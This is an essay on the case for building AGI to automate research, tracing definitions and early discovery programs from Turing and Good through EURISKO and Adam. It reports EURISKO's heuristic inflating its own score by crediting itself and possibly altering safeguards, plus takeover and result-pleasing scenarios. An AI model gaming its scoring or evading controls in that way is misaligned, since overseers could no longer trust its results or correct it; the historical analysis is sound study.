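# Why people pursue artificial general intelligence and the promise of automating all research

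## What artificial general intelligence means and why it is expected to automate research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need to think, such as translating a letter, playing chess or spotting a tumour on a scan. Most AI systems have each been good at only one kind of problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would do far better than the best people in practically every field. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, have said that they mean to build AGI. One reason they give, which is much older than the companies, is that a machine that can do any kind of thinking could do all scientific and mathematical research, and do it faster than people can.

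People disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on a test either. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Some of this disagreement is about the machines themselves, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasts, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to people using "AGI" to mean different things.

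### Three definitions and what each makes the goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He defined AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or have any other ability its job did not require. Gubrud did not want such systems, and warned that rival states would feel they had to race for them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military",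 so its readers would not guess where the term came from.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights work by what people pay for it, so bookkeeping counts for much more than pure mathematics, which employs few people. A system could in principle meet the definition without ever proving a new theorem. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement that used a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The term had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, because some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any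 declaration of AGI.

A third family of definitions compares AI with the human mind, without considering economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a theory of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores predate the models of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties, and propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

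The goal of this third definition is to understand which abilities make up a mind and which of them a machine has. Burnell and colleagues call a machine with every human cognitive capability a "philosophical milestone", though they also look forward to the scientific tools it would bring. Critics doubt that such definitions are as neutral as they look. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes an earlier Google DeepMind scheme of this type among "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which start from the wish for a common measure and, at least at first, specify no larger purpose.

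The choice matters a lot for research, because most adults don't do research. A machine could match a well-educated adult in all ten areas and still be unable to find a new drug. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets AGI at roughly the level of the median person. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that equals human experts in every area falls between these two levels, and taking over research would require about that level of ability. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* only for AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. So a company may reach AGI by one definition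 and still be far from automating research.

*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Automating all research would require both breadth and a high level of ability.

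### The steps of research

Research has several steps, and a machine may be good at some of them and useless at others. Suppose someone's home-made bread has come out flat since November.

She first chooses a question: why does her dough no longer rise? She reads what others have written and learns that yeast works slowly in the cold, so she forms the hypothesis that her kitchen is too chilly. To test it, she divides one batch of dough between two bowls, leaves one on the counter and puts the other somewhere warm. The warm dough rises. The following weekend she checks the result with a fresh packet of yeast, in case the first was odd. She explains what she found to her brother, who has the same trouble, and they both put it to use by warming their dough every winter.

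A scientist testing a drug follows the same steps with more equipment, and a mathematician replaces the experiment with a proof. The steps also overlap, because after a failed test people often go back to the reading or realize they asked the wrong question.

In the bread example, the reading and guessing took minutes, but the dough took hours, and no amount of cleverness could have made it rise at once. The question also came from a person who wanted bread. Full research automation means that machines do everything from choosing the question to checking the result, with little or no human help. Not all advocates of research automation want it to go that far. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years, but it reserves for people a long-term role in "deciding what is worth doing".

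### The argument in five premises

People have put the case for automated research in many ways. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. Research is cognitive work.
2. A general machine can do any cognitive work that people can do.
3. People can copy such a machine as often as their hardware allows, and run the copies fast.
4. So all research can happen sooner than it would if people did it alone.
5. That is good, and it is therefore a reason to build the machine.

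The ability to copy machines is the strongest part of the argument. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that a human expert takes some twenty years to educate, whereas a machine's software can run on as many computers as are available. Machines also do not get tired, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy includes the original's memory, so it starts with everything the original has learned.

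They also estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Together, these multiply "effective compute" (computing power after allowing for better algorithms) by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. After ten years of tenfold growth, effective compute would be ten billion times larger, so for every AI system running today, there could be more copies running than there are people on Earth.

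Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues would expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. A job costing a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues give reasons to doubt them: more capable systems may need far more computing, and AI companies may use much of the new capacity for their own experiments. Running more copies also helps only if a single copy can do the work, since even ten billion copies of a system that cannot think of a good hypothesis may produce only poor ones.

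In the fourth premise, "all" means all the research that people could do, or could have done eventually, but it does not promise an answer to every question. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can count on it to cure ageing or restore the climate. If something is physically impossible, faster research can only help people discover that sooner.

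In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a typical version of the last premise (Altman, 2026). He expects people with cheap and powerful AI to improve everyone's quality of life, "especially with discovery of new science".

### What the argument takes for granted

The five premises leave out at least six assumptions that must also hold before anyone should accept the conclusion.

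The argument that AGI will automate research assumes that generality is attainable. Hassabis says present systems do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of what they were told, and reason unevenly. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing he could not have done himself, only faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The argument relies heavily on speed, but the missing spark is a serious problem if good hypotheses need it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not produce a general machine.

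The scientific case for AGI also depends on a general machine outperforming specialised tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins, is superhuman at that task but can do nothing else. If a few hundred such programs could make the discoveries people hope for, the wish for faster science would be a reason to build them rather than AGI.

Another assumption is that thinking limits the pace of research. Gubrud believed something similar about industry and war. He argued that people set the scale of both, and that they had held back the pace of weapons development in the Cold War because even frightened engineers need rest. The assumption is false in the bread example, because the baker was waiting for the dough. Research on a slow disease may be similar, because researchers have to wait for the disease to progress, while research in pure mathematics may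 involve much less waiting. Once the other steps become fast, the slowest step, called the bottleneck, sets the pace of the whole process.

Somebody must be able to check the results. A machine that produces a thousand explanations in an hour adds little to knowledge if an expert needs a week to test each one. Checking is easier in some fields than in others. Software can check every step of a proof written as code, but confirming that a drug is safe requires people to take it.

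Correct discoveries don't always produce benefits that people want. Some discoveries can be harmful, and METR notes that the abilities which advance medical research could also help with designing pathogens. The gains can also go to only a few people, and Altman himself writes that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in them. Other discoveries can go unused, such as a treatment that nobody pays to manufacture.

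Finally, the machine has to do what its makers intend. Altman concedes that these systems will become "increasingly difficult to predict" as they advance. METR describes the worst case, in which machines that run large parts of companies, armies or governments use that power against human intentions. A research machine could fail less visibly, by learning to produce results that please its makers, true or not. That would make its results harder to check, especially if the same kind of machine does the checking.

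Someone can accept part of this list and reject the rest. A person may expect machines to do excellent research but doubt that cures will come much sooner, because trials take years. Another may agree that cures would come sooner but think AGI is a bad way to get them, because specialised tools would be safer. Showing that machines can do research would therefore not settle whether that would speed up progress or justify building AGI.

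### Motives and justifications

People also pursue AGI for reasons other than faster research. Some are curious. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference, said in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024) that he and others wanted "to build a thinking machine" rather than tools. Some are altruists, and OpenAI's Charter gives the benefit of all humanity as the company's mission. Some want profit, since a machine that could do most paid work would be worth a fortune to its owner. Some companies and states are driven by rivalry, and would rather nobody had AGI than see a competitor have it first. Safety can be a reason to build AGI as well as to stop, and OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. Others hope that machines will find treatments for ageing in time to extend their own lives.

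People's stated reasons for pursuing AGI are easily confused with the causes of their choices and with justifications for them. An engineer who joins an AGI laboratory may sincerely say that she wants to help cure cancer, but she may have chosen the job because of the salary, the colleagues or the computers. Jiaxuan You, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many people choosing between an old-fashioned institute and a well-funded one with the goal of building AGI would pick the latter. A company can therefore benefit from announcing the goal, whatever else it believes. Hassabis has likewise acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously. His forecast was therefore partly an attempt to persuade, though that does not make it wrong.

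Whether anyone should build the machine depends on whether the premises are true and the assumptions hold, not on the engineer's sincerity. A founder might bring about the cure or a disaster, whether they are kind or care only for money. Charters, essays and interviews show the reasons people give. To find the cause of a decision, one would want to know what people did when their reasons conflicted, for instance when caution would have meant losing a lead over a competitor. To judge whether the decision was justified, one has to look at the machines, what they have discovered, and what became of the discoveries.

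## Ultraintelligent machines and the first programs that made discoveries, 1950 to 2009

People wanted to mechanize reasoning before computers existed. In the 1680s the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a language in which every concept had its own symbol and the rules for combining symbols were as exact as those of arithmetic. Two people who disagreed could then say "let us calculate" and work out who was right. Leibniz also designed a machine that could multiply and divide, but he never finished the language, so the machine could only work with numbers.

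### Turing's warning and Good's last invention

The mathematician Alan Turing took up a similar hope once the first electronic computers were running. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, questioned the common belief that a machine cannot think for people. He argued that engineers could build machines that closely imitated a human mind and learned from experience. Such machines would make mistakes but occasionally produce something new and interesting. They would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. Turing expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear was mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines meant. He also said people should expect the machines to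 take control at some stage.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a milder warning that Turing gave in the same year. Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled.

Turing said little about how the machines would go on improving. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with him on German ciphers during the war, offered an explanation. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is a good enough designer, people can set it to design a better one. They would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" and would no longer need to work. The argument therefore included the hope of automating all research from the beginning. It also included the danger, since Good thought the result might be either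 a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Three years later, Good (1962) described how people might get that far in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He concluded that most of the difficulty lay in matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Engineers who managed that could probably build a machine with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a little more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month", and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

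The best-known version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and ought to be able to design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

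The steps follow if a better machine is always a better designer, but they don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If every machine is 10% better than the one before, then after 25 rounds the machines are more than ten times as good as the first. If instead the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the last, the machines improve for ever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument doesn't show which case is the real one, and economists later wrote equations to find out what would decide it. In 1962, however, Good had used "explosive" to mean only far faster than had ever occurred in any science. A few rounds of large gains might be enough for that, even if the gains later stopped.

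People often quote Good's conclusion without its ending. For example, *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, stops the quotation after "the last invention that man need ever make". The full sentence, reprinted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But a machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already trustworthy, and Good did not explain how anyone would know that it was.

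Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He gave little direct argument for this, though he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but allowed that its value could be negative. In a 1962 essay, he expected machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and to cause unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought they would need to give political and economic advice to compensate. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to join together. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep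 people from preventing a machine takeover.

In the 1965 paper, Good still thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. But he had also allowed that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information, and write poetry that gifted people would call uninspired. In that case he would look to specially bred human geniuses for the explosion in science, though he thought such a limit was unlikely. An editor's note after the 1962 essay adds that some problems may be so hard that even an excellent machine would progress slowly, and that human scientists may get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Its example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the objection does not depend on it.

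### A forecast for 1967

Good was guessing about machines that nobody knew how to build, but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a working program. In November 1957 Simon gave a speech, written with Newell and published in 1958, predicting that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

Their program, the Logic Theorist, first ran in 1956. They had written it with the programmer Cliff Shaw to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. The simplest method is to start from the axioms and write down everything that follows, but that list grows so quickly that the theorem may never appear. To prove B, the Logic Theorist searched for an established theorem of the form "if A then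 B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it searched for "if A then B" and then tried to prove "if B then C". It repeated this procedure on each new goal until it reached a statement that was already established. It also used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often save work but can fail, such as trying theorems that have a similar form to the goal.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. One of its proofs was neater than Whitehead and Russell's, but all the theorems had been proved before. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved more than 200 theorems of the same kind in a few minutes, using a mechanical procedure that can determine whether any statement in this part of logic is a theorem. The Logic Theorist's heuristics were an advance in making machines search as people do, but proving these theorems did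 not require them.

A proof can be new to a programmer without being new to mathematics. In 1962 Good praised a machine proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof treats the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. He thought it was better than the programmers would have found themselves, but Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof in the fourth century.

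The ten years ended in 1967 without an important new theorem from a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, a problem that mathematicians had been attempting since 1852. The theorem was important, but Appel and Haken devised the proof, and the computer worked through the nearly 2,000 cases to which they had reduced the problem.

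### Programs that searched for molecules and laws

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, was more useful to scientists because it helped chemists find the structure of a molecule. For example, a sample with the formula C₂H₆O could be ethanol, the alcohol in wine, or dimethyl ether, which is used in spray cans. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Ethanol yields many fragments of mass 31, while dimethyl ether yields more of mass 45, so a tall peak at 31 points to ethanol.

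A larger formula may allow thousands of structures. DENDRAL first used rules supplied by chemists to work out which groups of atoms the sample probably contained. It then systematically generated every structure that fitted, predicted how each would break up, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measured spectrum. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper about a later program of his own, Lenat recalls that chemists had claimed in leading journals to have found every possible structure for certain formulas, and that DENDRAL often found omissions. He classes this as problem solving, not discovery. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, worked out new rules for how some families of molecules break up, which the team published in a chemistry journal in 1976.

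BACON searched for numerical laws instead. Pat Langley began the program in the late 1970s and developed it with Simon and others. Its main heuristics were simple. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON recorded a law. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product.

BACON could use these rules to rediscover Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The table shows the steps using modern figures, where D is a planet's average distance from the Sun (with the Earth's distance as 1) and P is the number of years it takes to orbit.

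| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those as well. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, so the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance.

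Kepler announced this law in 1619 after many years of work, but he had more to do than BACON. The program started from a table with two columns, both relevant, while Kepler had to decide that distances and periods were worth comparing. The distances were available only because Copernicus had put the Sun in the middle, and the best observations came from Tycho Brahe's decades of watching the sky. Yulin Qin and Simon later gave similar figures to 14 people without telling them what the numbers measured, and four of them found the law. Simon took such results as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem solving, but they are at least as good evidence that finding the formula was the easy part of Kepler's work.

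### AM, EURISKO and the choice of language

Douglas Lenat finished his program AM at Stanford in 1976. He started it with basic concepts about sets and 243 heuristics for inventing new concepts, looking for examples of them and rating how interesting they were, but gave it no table of data or theorem to prove. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the results seemed to bring the dream of superintelligent machines "to our doorstep".

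Haase reconstructed how AM reached the prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another, one heuristic made the overlap a new concept. AM had been breaking numbers into factors, and some of the sets of factors were pairs. It collected the numbers that broke up only in this way, such as 7, which is only 1 × 7. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting group, so AM tried adding primes. It then produced the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

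AM had needed a good deal of help to get from sets to numbers. It had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they were the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a way to make lists of the same length equal, and did so by replacing every item with the letter T. Three apples and three chairs both became T, T, T. Lenat saw that these rows of Ts behaved like whole numbers and named the concept "Numbers". Haase points out that Lenat, not AM, connected a particular row of Ts with the general idea of three. CANONIZE also could not process its own output further, so AM used it only once. Haase thought that a discovery program will get stuck unless it can use its new concepts to form the next ones.

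When AM got stuck, Lenat at first blamed its fixed supply of heuristics, which suited sets better than the fields it had moved into. So he built EURISKO to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. This was much harder than he had expected, and the difficulty led him to a different explanation of why AM had worked at all.

AM stored each concept as a short program in the language LISP. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM changed "set" to "list", it got a definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short LISP programs, and that many of these described useful mathematics because LISP has deep roots in mathematics. When AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, most changes produced rubbish. The same happened when he let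 heuristics modify one another, because many of them were more than a page long. EURISKO began to do better after he split the heuristics into dozens of small labelled parts, with about three lines of code in each instead of sixty.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown presented this as a lesson about how much representation matters, and asked where the meaning of a machine's concepts "really resides". They conceded a lot by putting "appear" in the title. If a program's discoveries depend largely on the language it uses, much of the credit belongs to whoever chose that language. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a more awkward criticism the same year. They found that Lenat's published account of AM did not match the program closely enough for readers to tell which parts had produced the discoveries.

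Three years later, Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors: the heuristics, the representation and, most recently, the amount of common knowledge a machine needs about the world. Nobody had tested any of them rigorously, and Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong. He hypothesized that AM's operations for combining concepts led to so many interesting ideas that almost any search would have found some. He cited a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University that applied such operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. The program did not alter the internal code of its starting concepts, which is evidence against Lenat's account of LISP. On either view, a person had chosen something that made the discoveries easy to reach.

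EURISKO's most famous success was in the war game Traveller. Players in the 1981 tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships and more than a hundred pages of rules to follow. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand. The journalist George Johnson describes each concept as a box with slots for information. The box for an energy gun, for example, lists the types of weapon it belongs to. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to write new design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

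Lenat divided the credit for the victory about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO. Every morning he read what it had produced overnight, removed the heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He also admitted that it had found loopholes in the game and no principles of naval design. Under one rule, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

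EURISKO did produce something of practical interest in three-dimensional microchip design, a compact device that performs two logical operations at once. Only about one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting, so it was useful to have a machine search through them, and that was still enough for the search to succeed. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and found about 200 concepts worth keeping, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that great minds might already have found most of what shallow methods could find there.

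### A new theorem and a robot biologist

A computer finally proved a theorem that had defeated people in 1996. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had proposed a short set of equations for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". If "+" stands for "or" and n for "not", two of his equations say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

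Boolean algebra obeys all three, but nobody could prove that everything that obeys them is a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to his students. William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, gave it to a program called EQP. The program combined equations to derive new ones, simplified them and discarded those too long to be promising. After about eight days, it found a proof short enough for mathematicians to check by hand.

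The proof came 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It was new, and the program did the decisive reasoning. The theorem was arguably not important enough to satisfy their forecast, since little else in mathematics depended on it. They had also predicted that a computer would discover the theorem, but Robbins had supplied the question. Steve Winker, also at Argonne, had already shown that proving a simpler condition would be enough, which made EQP's task easier. The result was therefore strong evidence that a machine could find an original proof, but it did little to show that a machine could decide what was worth proving.

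Adam, which Ross King of Aberystwyth University and his colleagues described in 2009, carried out more of the steps of research than the earlier programs, including the laboratory work. It searched for the genes that code for certain enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew the reactions these enzymes catalyse but not the genes responsible. Adam had a logical model of the yeast's chemistry. When an enzyme had no known gene, it looked up genes for the same enzyme in other species and searched the yeast's DNA for similar sequences. Each match was a hypothesis. To test it, Adam took yeast that lacked the gene, grew it with selected nutrients and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. Robotic equipment moved the samples and took the measurements, and software analysed the results and chose further experiments.

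Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence in its database. King's team then tested some of the conclusions by hand and confirmed that three genes code for one of the enzymes. They also found that other scientists had already published good evidence, missing from Adam's database, for six of the 20 hypotheses. This agreement suggests that Adam's methods were sound, though it makes the discoveries less new. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams objected that a machine of this kind could only fill in the details of an existing theory. King's team had indeed written the theory into Adam in advance, along with the kinds of questions it could investigate and the kinds of experiments that could answer them.

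### What nobody had yet tested

Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking, and no such machine existed between 1950 and 2009. EURISKO was the closest attempt at the loop he described. Lenat stored its control code in a form the program could modify, hoping it would improve itself. It made occasional small improvements elsewhere in its code, but according to Lenat its changes to the control code always caused bugs. This shows that a program that can rewrite itself can't necessarily improve itself, but it is little evidence of what a machine with Newton's abilities could do.

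No one built a general researcher either. Lenat applied EURISKO to eight fields, more than most programs of the time attempted, but he had to prepare each one. He came to think that a suitable field must be largely unexplored and must offer a way to simulate experiments or carry them out directly. Simulation also limits what a machine can find. Lenat wrote that a program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. A machine that could learn an unfamiliar subject and find its own way of describing it might have escaped these limits, but no one had such a machine.

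The effect on the pace of science was also unknown. Most of these programs worked on symbols inside a computer, where experiments need few resources and give results quickly. Adam could start a thousand experiments in a day, but its yeast still had to grow. King's team showed that a machine could do a biologist's experiments, but did not show that biology as a whole would advance faster if many laboratories had such machines. Nor had anyone shown that the discoveries would benefit people. Results such as a winning fleet of imaginary spaceships and a property of Boolean algebra did little to settle that question.

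In one small case, Lenat's program EURISKO did not do what he intended. It scored each heuristic by how useful it had been, and one new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat was excited until he saw that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Other heuristics could inflate their scores in similar ways, and because they had access to all of the code, they could also have altered any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved part of the code to a protected area that the rest of the program could not change. He could do this because he understood EURISKO and it had no comparable understanding of him. Nobody would have that advantage over the ultraintelligent machine Good had in mind.

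## The reasons given when the first AGI projects were founded, 1993 to 2019

By the early 1990s most AI researchers had turned to narrow problems such as recognising speech or scheduling deliveries. The people who still wrote about machines that would surpass humans were mostly outsiders, including a science-fiction writer, a teenager on a mailing list and an inventor. Some of their readers later founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and took many of their reasons for doing so from this writing.

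### Four people who expected superhuman machines

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought nobody could use existing ideas to foresee what came after it.

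Vinge expected faster progress by analogy with evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran these imagined trials much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. But imagined trials have the same limit that Lenat saw in simulated ones, because some discoveries require observation, as the discovery of bacteria required a microscope.

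Vinge thought the Singularity might kill everyone, and he did not urge anyone to bring it about. He wrote that he would sometimes rather be a thousand years from it than twenty. He also thought that connecting people more closely with computers and with one another was an easier route to superhuman intelligence. But he believed that no government could prevent the Singularity if it was possible, because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. OpenAI's founders later used a similar argument as a reason to build AGI themselves.

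At 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a mailing list about an essay he had just published online. In the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He reasoned that nobody knew which goals, if any, were worth pursuing, and that a much greater mind would be more likely to find out, so the sensible first step was to create one. When someone on the list asked in 1998 which of two futures he would prefer, he replied that it made no difference to him: "What matters is that the intelligence exist."

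The weakness in this argument is that a mind might discover what is worth doing and then do something else. In 1999 Yudkowsky was still planning practical steps towards the Singularity, and in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to carry them out. It was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. By 2001 he had seen the problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated whether such a mind would benefit the world as a separate question, and tried to work out a design that would make it benevolent. He now wants nations to ban the development of superintelligence.

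Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for blind people, was more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. He used the falling price of computing to forecast machines of human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He hoped that people would merge with the machines and stop ageing. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, shared this hope. It was also personal for Kurzweil. He would be 97 in 2045, and he had written a book with the physician Terry Grossman on how to stay healthy until medicine could extend life indefinitely.

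Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, has the ambition closest to research automation. He says that since he was about 15 he has wanted to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He has described this machine as an optimal scientist. In 1991 he proposed rewarding a program for getting better at predicting the world, so that it would look for things it could still learn about. In 2003 he described the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help it reach its goal. This would prevent the bugs that EURISKO introduced whenever it altered its control code, but such proofs are so hard to find that the design remained on paper.

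### A name for the goal

These people had no common name for what they wanted to build. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was editing a book about machines with general intelligence and asked acquaintances for a title. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked at Goertzel's AI company, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither of them knew that Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. The book came out in 2007, and the first AGI conference took place in Memphis the following year.

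The name distinguished the authors' work from "narrow" AI but didn't specify what would count as success. In 2007, Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, proposed defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate the total exactly. Under this definition, someone who wanted better science might begin with general intelligence, because a laboratory is one of the environments an agent could work in and a discovery is one of the goals it could achieve.

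### The cost of delay

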